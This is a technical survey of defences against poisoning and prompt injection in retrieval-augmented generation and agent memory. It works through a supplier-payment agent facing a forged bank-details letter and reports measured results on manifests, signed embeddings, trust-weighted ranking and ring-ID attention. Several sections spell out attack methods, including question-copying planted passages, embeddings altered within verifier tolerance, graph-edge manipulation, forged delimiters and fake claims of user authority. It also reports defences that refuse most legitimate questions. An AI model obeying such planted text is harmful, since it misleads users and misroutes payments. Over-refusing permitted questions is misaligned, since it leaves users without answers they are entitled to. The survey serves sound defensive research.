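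Patil counters the insider by checking the numbers themselves. The current version of RAGShield extracts each dollar amount and percentage, works out what it refers to and compares it with the same figure in other sources. In tests on five publications of the US tax agency, it detected all 430 altered figures, while a filter based on embeddings missed 81.6%. The test favoured the system, because Patil altered only figures that appeared in at least two passages and built the list of correct values from the same publications. When an attacker who knew the design tried seven ways of disguising a number, such as writing it in words, three got past the extraction step.

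For the payment agent, such a comparison would catch the changed digit in B if the supplier's contract or old invoices also show the account number. It would work poorly when a supplier really changes banks, because every older document would contradict the correct new number. Patil handles yearly tax changes with a calendar of expected updates, but suppliers do not change banks on a schedule.

### Vectors and graph entries outside the hash

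A hash of the text does not cover the embeddings that the retrieval program searches. An intruder could leave C's text unchanged and replace its embedding with one that matches any question about supplier payments. C would then reach the context far more often, and its hash would still be valid each time. Wanger surveyed the documentation of seven widely used vector stores and found none that checks the integrity of its vectors by default.

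Wanger's proposed defence, VectorPin, signs a record containing hashes of the text and its embedding, along with the name of the model that produced the embedding. Any later change to the embedding makes signature verification fail. Wanger states that VectorPin gives no protection if the attacker holds the private key or gets a malicious embedding signed at ingestion.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis studied that second case, in which a publisher supplies harmless text with misleading embeddings and signs both. A verifier can recompute each embedding from its text and compare the two. But rounding errors vary with the processor and the number of texts it handles at once, so the embeddings may not match exactly even when the publisher is honest. Verifiers therefore tend to accept close matches, and an attacker can exploit this with a misleading embedding that falls within the tolerance.

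How much slack is dangerous follows from the geometry. Take a question whose embedding lies at an angle θ_g from the correct fragment and θ_c from the nearest wrong one. The correct fragment wins by the margin

m = θ_c − θ_g.

If the verifier accepts any embedding within an angle α of the recomputed one, the attacker can turn the wrong fragment's embedding towards the question by α. The wrong fragment then ranks first whenever m < α. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis calculated the share of questions exposed in this way, using a standard set of questions about Wikipedia passages and counting only those for which the correct passage originally ranked first:

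| Cosine similarity required | Angle allowed | Exposed, BGE-M3 model | Exposed, MiniLM model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99999 | 0.26° | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| 0.999 | 2.56° | 24.6% | 16.8% |
| 0.99 | 8.11° | 74.9% | 54.7% |
| 0.904 | 25.31° | 100% | 98.4% |

The last row shows the tolerance they derived for an embedding model that computes with 8-bit numbers, as small devices often do to save time. The figures are shares of questions that an attacker could target one at a time, and some wrong fragments would do little harm. In a full test on the Raspberry Pi, they added a note claiming that the requested information was not in the collection, and chose its embedding to bring it into the context. Under the loosest tolerance, correct answers fell from 75% to 39%. With a required similarity of 0.999, the note reached the context for only 2% of questions, and 74% of answers were correct.

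The proposed remedy relies on the compressed codes that many vector stores keep in place of full embeddings. The verifier computes its own codes from the text, allows a difference only where rounding could explain it, and then replaces the stored codes with its own. This check accepted every honest embedding in the samples on three kinds of computer. A company with the text and enough computing power can more simply discard any embeddings it receives and make its own. Making embeddings for 950 passages took about 29 minutes on the Raspberry Pi, which is why publishers ship them ready-made.

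Some systems also use a model to extract short descriptions of people, things and rules from their documents, and store them in a graph. The study of building rules found that descriptions from an unapproved document still reached the prompt after the system had filtered out the document's fragments. Such systems therefore have to enforce the manifest before indexing, so that the model does not extract descriptions from unapproved documents.

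Even if every text and embedding is intact, a search service run by another company could return genuine fragments but leave out the most relevant one. *Authenticated Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Outsourced Vector Databases* (2026) has the service return Merkle proofs, the data owner's signature and a proof of the similarity scores it computed during the search, so that the client can check the search as well as the fragments.

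### False alarms

A hash check fails in the same way whether an account number has changed or a space has been added. If the company updates the software that extracts text from PDFs, the new version may break lines differently and cause thousands of fragments to fail the check. Normalising spaces and line endings prevents many of these failures. Stronger normalisation is risky, because spacing can carry meaning in a table of figures.

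Re-splitting causes more trouble. If an engineer reduces the fragment size from 400 tokens to 300, nearly every fragment begins and ends in a new place, so almost no fragment hash matches even though no document has changed. The program should therefore also keep a hash of the whole document, so that it can verify the document, split it again and issue new fragment records. It needs to retire the old records at the same time, or the old fragments will still pass the check.

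Strict checks in software distribution can set off many such alarms. *A Difference Without a Distinction* tested a rule that raises an alert when the full identity on a package's signing certificate changes. That identity can include a branch or version name, which changes in ordinary releases. The rule raised alerts for 125 of 165 packages with at least two signed releases (75.8%). People who see that many false alarms will probably start to ignore alarms, including the one about the supplier register.

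### Tracing a passage and revoking its source

Since hashes and signatures let some poisoned text through, the company also needs a way to remove it afterwards. Xu and colleagues class four defences under integrity and provenance. Two control or document what the system uses, and the other two trace harmful answers back to passages. *RAGtrap* bases its clean-up on records made at ingestion. For each fragment, it stores the web address, supplier, hash, time and any detector verdicts, and signs them together.

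The system keeps two indexes. One maps each hash to the records with that hash, so an investigator who has a suspicious passage can look up who supplied it. The other maps each source to everything it supplied. When the operator revokes a source, the system deletes all its fragments and refuses later ones.

Kapelinski and Kreutz tested the lookup on 1,000 passages, half of them poisoned. It took 78.7 microseconds per passage, while two methods that use a language model to identify poisoned passages took 64.5 milliseconds and 1.7 seconds. The comparison is of limited value because the language models judge whether a passage is poisoned, and they need no stored record to do it. *RAGtrap* only returns the name of the passage's supplier, and somebody else has to decide whether that supplier is compromised.

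To test revocation, the experimenters planted 618 poisoned fragments in 206 documents. Deleting every affected document also removed 672 clean fragments, while revoking the attacker's source removed exactly the 618 poisoned ones. Revocation was this precise because the experimenters had given all the poisoned fragments one source identity and the clean fragments others. The test shows that the index works and how much clean content can be lost by deleting whole documents, but not how well revocation would work if labels were wrong or an attacker used many sources.

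The lookup also depends on having the exact text. It traced 99% of poisoned passages when they were unaltered, and missed the rest because a clean source had supplied identical text. When each passage had a 30% chance of being rewritten, the share traced fell to 69%, and at a 50% chance it fell to 50%. An investigator who copies a passage from an answer or a reformatted log may therefore find no match. Kapelinski and Kreutz recommend logging the identifiers of the fragments used for each answer and reading the stored text back from the collection. Their design also assumes an honest operator whose private key stays secret. They ran it in memory, without a production database.

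If the company learned that a thief had taken over the supplier's mailbox, revoking that source would delete C and every genuine invoice from the same address. The company could use the time field to delete only the emails that arrived after the break-in. D would stay in the collection, because its record lists the payment agent as its source.

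## Filtering and ranking retrieved fragments by source

Labels and hashes offer protection only when a program acts on them. The program can first do so just after the search, before the model reads any of the candidate fragments. It can drop every fragment that does not come from an approved document, or it can keep them all and raise the scores of those from trusted sources so that they fill the context. Researchers have measured both approaches. The two are more similar than they look, because a large enough bonus for trusted sources works as a filter.

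### Dropping whatever is not in the manifest

A master's thesis by Yingyan He, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (November 2026), tests a hard filter on an assistant that answers questions about UK building regulations, such as the minimum width of an escape stair. Yingyan He registered the hypotheses and pass marks on 4 October, before running the first attack, so could not choose them to fit the results.

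The assistant runs on LightRAG, an open-source RAG program that also builds a graph. During indexing, a language model reads each fragment and writes short descriptions of the entities (things) mentioned in it and the relations between them. When a question arrives, LightRAG puts both fragments and descriptions into the context. Indexing two government publications produced 850 fragments, 12,113 entities and 22,751 relations.

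Yingyan He wrote 150 questions, each with a correct value and a false one for the attacker to plant. An attack counted as successful only if the answer gave the false value, left out every correct value and was not a refusal. The result for each question was the majority outcome of three runs.

The text attack copied the target question word for word into a passage so that the search would find it. The passage also included a paragraph, written in the style of the regulations, that stated the false value. With five such passages per question, the attack succeeded on 33 of the 150 questions (22%). The search found the poisoned text every time even with a single passage, but extra passages helped by raising the poisoned text's share of the references in an answer from about 22% to 42%. The success rate leaves out some of the damage, because the correct value was missing from about 60% of the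 answers, often without the false value in its place.

A second attack targeted the graph. It planted passages with a false claim about where a rule applies to something that appears in several parts of the regulations, such as hot water. The attack succeeded on only 22 questions, although Yingyan He had predicted that it would work better than the text attack.

The defence had three layers, which could be switched on separately:

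- The source filter favours fragments from documents in the manifest.
- The graph check compares numbers in the graph with a table of 145 entries taken from the official text, and removes relations that contradict it.
- The answer check uses another model to test whether the cited evidence supports each sentence of the answer. If it does not, the system withholds the answer and advises the user to consult the original document.

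The source filter is technically a ranking formula:

score = α × similarity + β × trust − γ × outlier.

A fragment gets a trust value of 2 if its document is in the manifest with a matching hash, and −1 if the program cannot trace it to the manifest. The outlier term lowers the score of near-duplicates and of fragments that only one search method found. The difference in trust values was large enough to push planted fragments out of the 20 places in the context. In one run with all three layers on, the search returned about 55 planted fragments per attacked question, but none of the 2,876 fragments the model received in that run came from a planted document.

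### Eight combinations of the three layers

Yingyan He tested all eight combinations on a collection poisoned with the graph attack. None of them was run against the more successful text attack. Of the 150 questions, 72 were attacked and 78 were not:

| Layers switched on | Attack success rate | Attacked questions refused | Attacked questions answered correctly | Other questions answered correctly |
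|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 0% | 42% | 90% |
| Source filter | 2% | 0% | 86% | 92% |
| Graph check | 17% | 0% | 45% | 87% |
| Answer check | 5% | 72% | 5% | 15% |
| Source filter + graph check | 2% | 1% | 84% | 91% |
| Source filter + answer check | 0% | 77% | 19% | 32% |
| Graph check + answer check | 5% | 69% | 7% | 18% |
| All three | 0% | 80% | 17% | 23% |

Refusals count as wrong answers in the last two columns. To pass, a combination had to cut the undefended attack success rate by at least half, to 7.9% or less. Six of the seven defended combinations passed, but the four with the answer check did so by refusing most questions. With all three layers on, the system answered fewer attacked questions correctly than it did with no defence.

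In the main batch of runs, the answer check never found a sentence that the evidence contradicted, only sentences it could not confirm. Because LightRAG cites whole files, the check compared each sentence with many unrelated fragments. It withdrew nearly everything that the evidence did not state outright. A check against the exact fragments might do better.

The graph check made no measurable difference. Its table covered about half the questions, and the attack mostly relied on false claims about where a rule applies, which cannot be disproved with a table of numbers.

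The source filter alone doubled the share of attacked questions answered correctly, a gain of 44 percentage points. With the answer check also on, the filter added only 15 points, because the system then withheld many answers that the filter had made correct. Testing each layer separately would not have shown this interaction.

On an unpoisoned collection, the filter left accuracy unchanged, but the margin of error allowed for a loss of up to 4.6 points, just within the 5-point loss allowed for a pass. A variant that computed the outlier term differently lost 32 points. The test was also easy because every genuine document was in the manifest, so all the fragments received the same bonus, which could not change their order.

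### A genuine amendment outside the manifest

A harder case for a filter is a true document that nobody has added to the manifest yet. Building rules change by amendment, and users particularly need the newest ones. Yingyan He therefore indexed a genuine 2026 amendment to the regulations and wrote 20 questions that depended on it. The source filter was on throughout:

| Amendment | Questions answered correctly |
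|---|---|
| Not in the collection | 3 of 20 |
| In the collection but not in the manifest | 17 of 20 |
| In the collection and in the manifest | 16 of 20 |

The filter seemed harmless because the system answered just as well when the amendment was missing from the manifest. To find out why, Yingyan He recorded the full context for the 16 questions on which the amendment had distinctive wording. That wording appeared in the graph's descriptions for 14 of them and never among the fragments.

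LightRAG had written those descriptions while indexing the amendment, before the filter ran. The filter removes only fragments. A description may combine text from several documents without recording which ones, so the filter has no label to check.

The planted claims got through by the same route. With only the source filter on, 5 of 216 answers to attacked questions still gave the attacker's value, and none of the five cited a planted fragment. Yingyan He recorded the context three times for each of two similar cases in a later batch. The planted claim was in the descriptions all six times and never in the fragments. Two questions are too few to show how often this happens, but they show that a filter can remove every planted fragment and still let the planted claim through.

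Enforcing the manifest before indexing would close this route. It would also remove the amendment completely until somebody approved it, and the score on the 20 questions would presumably fall to about 3 in the meantime. Switching off the graph would have the same effect, as long as the filter stayed on. Without the filter, the text attack works even without the graph. In a run that searched fragments only, accuracy on the targeted questions fell from 92% to 71%.

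For the supplier-payment agent, a strict manifest is reasonable only if the company can quickly and reliably approve real changes to bank details. If approval takes a month, the agent will keep paying the old account until then.

Attackers cannot get past a manifest by rewording their text, because the filter does not check wording. Yingyan He tried three rewritten attacks against the full defence, and no planted fragment reached the context. But the attacks were rewritten in a single pass, and none was designed to exploit the graph's descriptions. The results also come from one system, one answering model and two long documents, and the person who built the defence wrote the questions.

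### Genuine records, selected by an outsider

An attacker can also exploit a graph without getting any text of their own into the context. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory*, studied agent memories that several people or programs write to. These memories link records through the entities they mention. The links (edges) help determine which records the agent reads, but the agent never sees them. By adding edges, one writer can change which of another writer's records the agent reads. Every selected record is genuine and correctly labelled, so a check on the records finds nothing wrong.

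HippoRAG2, one of the systems tested, selects records with Personalized PageRank. This method models a random walk that starts at the entities named in the question and follows graph edges. At each step, the walk returns to the start with probability α. HippoRAG2 selects the records that the walk visits most often.

Suppose the walker spends a share π(s) of the time at a starting entity s, whose existing edges have a total weight of str(s). If the attacker adds an edge of weight W from each starting entity to a chosen record, that record's score rises by roughly

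(1 − α) × Σ π(s) × W / (W + str(s)).

The record enters the selection if this gain is larger than the gap between its old score and the lowest score selected. In one of Fei and colleagues' examples, four starting entities each had a share of about 0.001 and edges with a total weight of 3. A fifth had a share of 0.012 and a total weight of 20. With α = 0.5 and W = 1, the gain is

0.5 × (4 × 0.001/4 + 0.012/21) ≈ 0.00079.

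The gap was 0.00076, so the formula predicted that the wrong record would narrowly be selected, and it was, in the last of the five places. An attacker who added six edges could change the selection for up to half of the questions that HippoRAG2 answers through its graph.

In one experiment, an agent had to send money to whichever of two authors was born first. A compromised agent that shared its memory added six edges, which moved an unrelated but trusted passage to the top of the ranking, and the money went to the wrong author. The attack succeeded on 14 of the 132 transfers that the agent got right without it.

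Applying the source check to the edges as well can remove correct records. Fei and colleagues flagged the attacker's edges and dropped every selected record within two links of one. The correct record then survived for 17% of attacked questions, compared with 50% with no defence. The attacker had attached the edges next to the victim's own records, so the check dropped those too.

Their alternative is to count an edge only if it touches a record belonging to the person who added the edge. Under this rule, the program still found the correct record for 59% of the questions, the same share as with no attack. The rule caused no measurable loss of recall (the share of needed records that the program finds) on a memory of two-person conversations, and a loss of at most 3.2 points on other collections. An attacker can still attach many of their own records to the question's entities and draw the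 walker away from the right ones. In the conversation memory, this could displace the correct record for at most 9.7% of questions. The rule also requires every edge to be labeled with the correct writer.

LightRAG's local search, which relies less on the graph's structure, did not change its selection in any of 36 tests. The leak through graph descriptions is therefore a separate weakness, but in both cases the source check covers the records or fragments and not everything that affects what the model reads.

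### Adding trust to the similarity score

A softer approach is to let trust influence the ranking without deciding it. Aegis, Karunanidhi's agent memory system, scores each memory with a weighted sum:

score = w_s × similarity + w_t × trust + other terms.

The weights w_s and w_t set how much similarity and trust count. The other terms cover factors such as the memory's age and past usefulness, and the comparison below assumes they are equal. The trust value is 0 for untrusted text, 0.5 for unknown, 0.7 for internal, 0.85 for privileged and 1 for system.

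Take an internal memory with similarity s₁ and an untrusted one with similarity s₂. The untrusted memory ranks higher if

w_s × s₂ > w_s × s₁ + w_t × 0.7.

Rearranging gives

s₂ − s₁ > w_t × 0.7 / w_s.

The right-hand side is the margin by which untrusted text must lead in similarity to overcome its lower trust. Aegis shipped with w_s = 0.60 and w_t = 0.15, so the margin was 0.15 × 0.7 / 0.60 = 0.175. Karunanidhi's corrected weights, w_s = 0.45 and w_t = 0.35, raise the margin to 0.544.

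Planted memories that copied the wording of a question gained about 0.32 in similarity over the genuine evidence. The table works through a pair with that difference:

| | Internal text | Untrusted text | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.50 | 0.82 | |
| Trust value | 0.7 | 0 | |
| Score, shipped weights | 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.405 | 0.60 × 0.82 = 0.492 | Untrusted |
| Score, corrected weights | 0.45 × 0.50 + 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.470 | 0.45 × 0.82 = 0.369 | Internal |

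The scores do not depend on whether either text is true. Suppose the internal text is the old entry in the supplier register and the untrusted text is a letter with new bank details. With the corrected weights, the letter scores 0.369 and drops below the register entry, whether it comes from a thief or from a supplier that really has moved to another bank.

Since similarity cannot exceed 1, the corrected margin of 0.544 means that an internal memory with a similarity above 1 − 0.544 = 0.456 ranks above any untrusted memory, even one that matches the question perfectly. Aegis gave the model 15 memories per question in these tests, so 15 internal memories above that level are enough to exclude all untrusted text. A collection of about 250 exchanges on related subjects can easily contain that many. The bonus then acts as a hard filter, much like the one in the building-regulations study.

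### What 360 false memories did

Karunanidhi measured the effect on LongMemEval, a standard test that hides the answer to each question in a long chat history. For each of 120 questions, a language model wrote a plausible false answer and three short exchanges that repeated it in the question's wording. This added 360 false memories, about 1.2% of the collection. The model didn't try variants to see which ranked best, so a determined attacker could probably do more damage.

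| Configuration | Questions answered correctly | Poison's share of the context | Poison ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack, no trust term | 30.0% | 20.0% | 100% |
| Attack, shipped weights | 31.7% | 20.0% | 87% |
| Attack, corrected weights | 47.5% | 8.8% | 2% |

The shipped weights made no statistically significant difference (p = 0.80), as expected from the margin, since 0.32 is well above 0.175. Karunanidhi had chosen the weights by intuition and derived the margin only later. The corrected weights recovered some of the lost accuracy but did not completely exclude the poison in this experiment, although Karunanidhi describes them as a hard exclusion.

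The content screening that rejected none of the 360 checks the format, looks for passwords and other secrets, applies rules for spotting injected instructions, and finally queries a language model. The false memories contained no secrets or instructions, so the screening had nothing to catch. It rejected 109 of about 124,000 genuine exchanges because they contained text that looked like a password.

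The screening worked reasonably well. The full version caught 83% of indirect prompt injections and wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences that contained suspicious words. Two widely used detectors flagged 42.8% of the same sentences. The version without the language model caught 62% of the injections and had a false alarm rate of 1.5%, which Karunanidhi's abstract wrongly pairs with the 83%. Most of the catches came from the search for secrets, because many test injections contained text resembling a password. The rules written to spot injections caught none of the indirect ones.

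Karunanidhi argues that a better screen would not solve the problem. The screen would still need a reliable record to check the claim against, as with the playlist figure. Patil's check of tax figures had such a record, but none exists for most of what an agent remembers about a user.

### When the answer comes from an untrusted source

In the first experiment, only the false memories were untrusted, so the label identified them perfectly. Karunanidhi built two more collections to remove this advantage.

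The first, Corpus M, had the same number of false memories, but Karunanidhi also marked many harmless exchanges as untrusted, so about 94% of the untrusted text was harmless. The corrected weights raised accuracy from 31.7% to 70.0%, so the trust term can help even when most of the text it demotes is harmless. However, none of the harmless untrusted exchanges contained an answer, so demoting them only removed distractions, and 70.0% is a best case.

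Corpus N, used in the test mentioned earlier, had no false memories. The answers were in untrusted text, and the corrected weights cut accuracy from 85.8% to 4.2%. No memory containing the answer reached the model for any of the 120 questions. In 96% of its answers, the model responded that it did not have the information, which is safer than inventing something.

Corpus N is an extreme case. Karunanidhi expects the loss to be proportional to the share of answers found in untrusted text, so a company with 10% of its answers there would lose about 10% of its answers. Nobody has measured this share in real deployments. An agent that handles incoming mail or searches the web probably depends on untrusted text for much of its work.

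An attacker can also use the weights to hide true information. If the attacker ensures that a fact arrives only through an untrusted channel, the agent will store it but may never retrieve it.

Karunanidhi tested only weights of 0.15 and 0.35 but argues that no weight would work, including those in between, because the lead an attacker can gain by copying a question's wording is about as large as the ordinary differences in similarity within the collection. This depends on the embedding model, and the tests used only one. With another model, similarities might spread more widely and leave room for a useful weight.

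### A quota for untrusted text

Karunanidhi proposes capping the number of places untrusted text can take, rather than lowering its score. With 15 places, the program might give untrusted text at most three and fill the rest from trusted sources. It could also reserve one or two places for untrusted text, so that a true answer from an outsider could still reach the model. Karunanidhi has not built this quota, and there is no known published test of it.

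The poisoning experiment suggests that the limit would have to be strict. Karunanidhi planted three false memories per question, which took up three of the 15 places in the context. A limit of three would have left them all in place, and accuracy would probably have stayed near 30%. Even a limit of one would have let one false memory reach the model.

If the program fills the reserved places with the untrusted texts most similar to the question, poison that copies the question's wording will tend to rank above honest texts. The payment agent might then receive the thief's letter instead of the supplier's. Requiring the reserved texts to come from different sources would help, unless the attacker controls several. The quota also relies on correct labels, as Karunanidhi points out.

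A related idea limits how much weight untrusted text carries, however often it appears. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) describes a memory that adjusts its beliefs as new observations arrive. The reliability of each observation is

r = min(trust in the channel, confidence in the content).

Persuasive wording therefore cannot raise an observation above the limit for its channel. In the test, an attacker tried to overturn a belief based on four trusted observations by sending a stream of false ones through a channel with a trust value of 0.2. The attack always failed, but it always succeeded when the memory judged reliability from the text alone. However, the researchers had written the false text to score highly. The protection held for channels with a trust value of up to 0.5, whatever the number of false observations, and broke down above about 0.55. The test predates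 Karunanidhi's proposal and did not cover a quota on places in the context.

### What to report besides attack success

The attack success rate does not distinguish refusals from correct answers, because the attacker fails in both cases. In Yingyan He's study, the two defences with a rate of 0% answered fewer than one in five attacked questions correctly. The source filter on its own let 2% of attacks through but answered 86% correctly, which makes it the better choice for users. A useful report therefore also gives the refusal rate and the clean accuracy.

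An evaluation should also explain what produced a low attack success rate. *Forget to Improve* (2026), a study of agents with limited memory, reports that adding a source term to the memory's scoring cut the success rate of injected entries from about 80% to zero. The study attributes the zero to the test's structure, because every injected entry scored below the trust threshold. When an attacker forged the origin of an entry, some attacks succeeded again. The zero therefore shows that the program applied its labels consistently, but it is little evidence of what happens when a label is wrong.

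Clean accuracy can also mislead if trusted documents contain all the answers, because a filter or a trust bonus then barely lowers it, as in Yingyan He's first test. The benchmark needs some questions that only an untrusted or unlisted source can answer, like those in Corpus N or the ones about the amendment. Testing Karunanidhi's two extra collections cost $11.22 in model fees, so expense is a weak reason to leave them out.

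Even then, automatic scoring can miss a successful attack. Yingyan He planted three fake amendment notices in undefended collections and collected 18 answers. All 18 repeated the false value and claimed that a 2026 amendment had replaced the original rule. The scoring program counted none as a successful attack because they also mentioned the correct value, and it marked many as correct. One typical answer gave the correct stair width of 800 mm as the 2019 rule and 900 mm as the current requirement.

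## Showing the trust labels to the model

A filter cannot remove all untrusted text, because the supplier-payment agent has to read documents like C to do its job. A program can at least show the model where C came from, by writing the label into the prompt or building it into the model itself. The label helps only if it makes the model give the text less weight.

### Marking text in the prompt

The simplest mark is a delimiter, a string of characters that shows where a retrieved fragment begins and ends. The developer uses the system prompt, which holds standing instructions, to tell the model that everything between the delimiters is data. An attacker who knows the closing delimiter can include it in the planted text, so some developers generate a new random string for every request.

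A source tag adds details from the provenance record. For C, it might read "Channel: incoming email. Sender: paper supplier (claimed). Trust level: untrusted." A credibility note gives a rating instead, such as 3 out of 5.

Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues proposed in 2024, marks a fragment throughout. The program might insert a special character between the words of C, or convert the whole text into an encoding such as Base64, and tell the model never to follow instructions in that form. If C contains a fake closing delimiter, the program marks that too. Encoding requires a model that can decode the text accurately, which smaller models may not be able to do.

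*Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) compared several marks on Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024. With no defence, injected instructions succeeded in 17% to 33% of attempts, depending on the test set. Delimiters cut the rate from 17.2% to 4.1% on maths-tutoring tasks, but only from 24.1% to 22.4% on a set of classification tasks. Random strings halved the rate on those classification tasks, to 12.1%, but raised it to 26.6% on the maths tasks. A developer who tested only one kind of task could easily choose a mark that made another kind less safe.

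### A tag is more text

A tag reaches the model as tokens in the same stream as the fragment it describes. Ye and colleagues built a way to measure what the model makes of it. They took passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one in the tags of five roles: system, user, the model's reasoning, the model's answer and tool output. They then trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal numbers, which tag surrounded a token. The words were the same under all five tags, so the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. For a token t with internal numbers h_t, its score for the user role is

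Userness(t) = P(user | h_t).

Next they took 200 real conversations and put the users' messages inside tool tags. Userness stayed between 76% and 88% on the four models tested, and the score for tool output never exceeded 20%. Userness would have dropped to about zero if the tags had determined it.

The score also predicted whether attacks worked. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, the success rate rose from 2% for the injected commands with the lowest Userness to 70% for those with the highest. The highest-scoring commands all came with a plain statement that they were from the user. A credibility note is the same sort of statement. The program's note that C is untrusted and the claim in C that it comes from the head of finance both reach the model as sentences, and nothing in the architecture makes the model give the program's sentence more weight.

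Ye and colleagues also found that the internal signal for system text weakens with distance from the start of the prompt, and that extra system tags did not restore it. If a developer explains the labels at the end of a long system prompt, the explanation may carry little authority. The four models had 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the largest commercial models may behave differently.

### Training the model to rank its sources

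Developers can also train a model to act on the trust labels. Wallace and colleagues (2024) proposed an instruction hierarchy in which the system prompt outranks the user's messages, and those outrank text from tools. The model learns to follow the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict. If a retrieved page contains a command to email the user's files to a stranger, the model should use the page as information and ignore the command.

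StruQ, by Chen and colleagues, makes the boundary harder to fake. A program outside the model puts the instruction and the data in separate parts of the input, with reserved tokens between them. The program also deletes any copies of those tokens from the data, so an attacker cannot imitate the boundary. The developers then fine-tune the model on examples in which the data contains an instruction and the correct answer ignores it. SecAlign, a later method, trains the model to prefer an answer that ignores the injected instruction over one that obeys it. Zhang and colleagues did not test StruQ, but in their tests SecAlign let through between 0% and 6.9% of attacks.

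Even when the boundary is secure, the model must still act on it, and training may teach it to use other cues. Ye and colleagues point to research in which fine-tuned models learned to rely on a passage's position in the prompt instead of its role. They argue that trained models mostly recognise familiar attacks rather than distinguish who is speaking. Such a model can miss a command in unfamiliar wording. It may also stop a real user from uploading a sensitive file because the request looks like an attack.

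### Ring IDs inside the model

Zhang and colleagues put the label into the model's arithmetic, where no wording can imitate it. The program gives every token a ring ID from 0 to 3:

| Ring | Source | In the supplier-payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The operator's system prompt | The developer's instructions |
| 1 | Text the model has generated | The agent's reasoning about this payment |
| 2 | The user and other permitted sources | The request to pay, A and B |
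| 3 | Untrusted external sources | C |

The agent wrote D, so a careless program would put it in ring 1 or 2 even though its content came from an email.

A model normally begins by looking up a list of numbers, E_tok, for each token tᵢ. The new design adds a second list, the origin embedding E_org, for the token's ring rᵢ:

before: xᵢ = E_tok[tᵢ]

after: xᵢ = E_tok[tᵢ] + α × E_org[rᵢ]

This resembles the rotation that ASIDE applies to data, but with four values instead of two. The learned scale α is a single number that starts at 0.1. The model's next step rescales each combined list to a standard size, so the ring's share shrinks if the token numbers grow during training. Training can raise α to compensate.

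The larger change is in attention, the step in which each token collects information from the tokens before it. The model scores how much token i should take from token j, and then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

before: aᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

after: aᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d + B[rᵢ, rⱼ]

weight of j = exp(aᵢⱼ) / (sum of exp(aᵢₘ) over every token m that i can use)

Here qᵢ and kⱼ are lists of d numbers that the model computes from the two tokens. The original score has no term for where either token came from. The attention bias B is a table of 16 learned numbers, one for each pair of rings, shared by all layers.

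When safety training begins, all entries in B are zero except B[1, 3] and B[2, 3], which have a large negative value, −δ. B[1, 3] limits how much untrusted text influences the model's own text. B[2, 3] does the same for the user's text, because user text that follows C could otherwise carry C's content forward. The system prompt needs no such entry because it comes first and tokens use only what precedes them.

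Suppose two earlier tokens, one from B and one from C, have equal scores for the agent's next word. Without the bias, each has a weight of 50%. With δ = 5 (a value chosen for illustration, since the paper gives none), the weight of C's token is

e⁻⁵ / (1 + e⁻⁵) ≈ 0.7%.

Training has two stages. The first uses about 105,000 ordinary examples of conversation, exam questions, maths and code, so that the model adapts to the new components without losing its abilities. It also adds two penalties on the origin embeddings of the system prompt, e₀, and the user, e₂:

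cos²(e₀, e₂) and max(0, |e₂| − |e₀| + m).

The cosine penalty pushes the system and user vectors towards a right angle, and the other penalty makes the system vector longer than the user vector by a margin m. The second stage uses 60,200 examples, of which 24,079 contain an injected instruction that the correct answer ignores. If the model obeyed one of these instructions, it would output a particular string, so a program can check whether it did.

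### Near-zero attack rates

Zhang and colleagues tested their own design on 4,375 held-out examples from the benchmark used in training and on three sets with other tasks. PI-Attack and DataSentinel are mostly classification, such as spotting spam, and Math-Tutor is free-form maths. The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3 8B:

| Defence | Held-out examples | PI-Attack | DataSentinel | Math-Tutor |
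|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 21.3% | 24.1% | 17.2% |
| Delimiters | 11.7% | 9.0% | 22.4% | 4.1% |
| SecAlign | 2.0% | 0.0% | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| Same safety training, no rings | 0.8% | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.3% |
| Rings | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Most of the improvement on this model came from the training examples, since the version without rings already had an attack success rate close to zero on three of the four sets. On DataSentinel, the percentages are consistent with a total of 58 attacks, so the rings stopped only five more. The rings helped more on Mistral 7B, where they cut the success rate on PI-Attack from 17.8% to 0.03%. Two of the separate detection programs also did well. One, PromptLocate, missed no attacks on two of the sets and 8% of attacks on Math-Tutor.

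The way the data was labeled probably made the task easier. In the safety-training examples, only the injected words were in ring 3, while the document around them was in ring 2. The labels therefore marked exactly which words were the attack, while the model without rings had to identify them without that help. The held-out examples come from the same data. In a real mailbox, the program would have to put all of C in ring 3, including the invoice number and bank details that the agent needs.

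Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their design suppresses harmless text in ring 3 as thoroughly as it suppresses an attack. The design works much like a filter inside the model. They suggest adding rings, such as one for trusted retrieved documents, but someone would then have to decide which documents belong in it.

Their test of usefulness does not measure this loss, because it uses 805 everyday requests with no retrieved documents. For each request, another model, Claude Sonnet 5, picks the better of two answers, one from the modified model and one from the original. A win rate of 50% means the two models are equally good. The ring models scored 48.8% (Llama), 49.5% (SmolLM2, a very small model), 60.9% (Qwen) and 42.7% (Mistral). When the experimenters skipped the first stage of training, the scores fell to between 18% and 29%, though attacks still failed. A more relevant test would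 use questions that only ring 3 text can answer, as Karunanidhi's Corpus N did for the trust bonus.

Removing the attention bias from a trained model made it less safe than a model with no defence. Attacks on Llama then succeeded on 72% of the held-out examples. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the origin embedding cannot protect the model on its own. That conclusion may be too strong, because the bias was present throughout safety training, so training put little pressure on the model to use the embedding. A fairer test would be to train a model with the embedding but without the bias.

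Only someone who can change a model's weights can add rings, so a company that rents a model over the internet would have to wait for the developer to add them.

### Obeying an instruction and believing a claim

The instruction hierarchy, StruQ and the ring examples all train a model not to obey commands in data. But if C contains a wrong account number and no command, a model that treats C as information is behaving as it was trained to. Rings would in principle suppress false statements too, but Zhang and colleagues tested only instructions and harmful requests, and left poisoned collections to later work.

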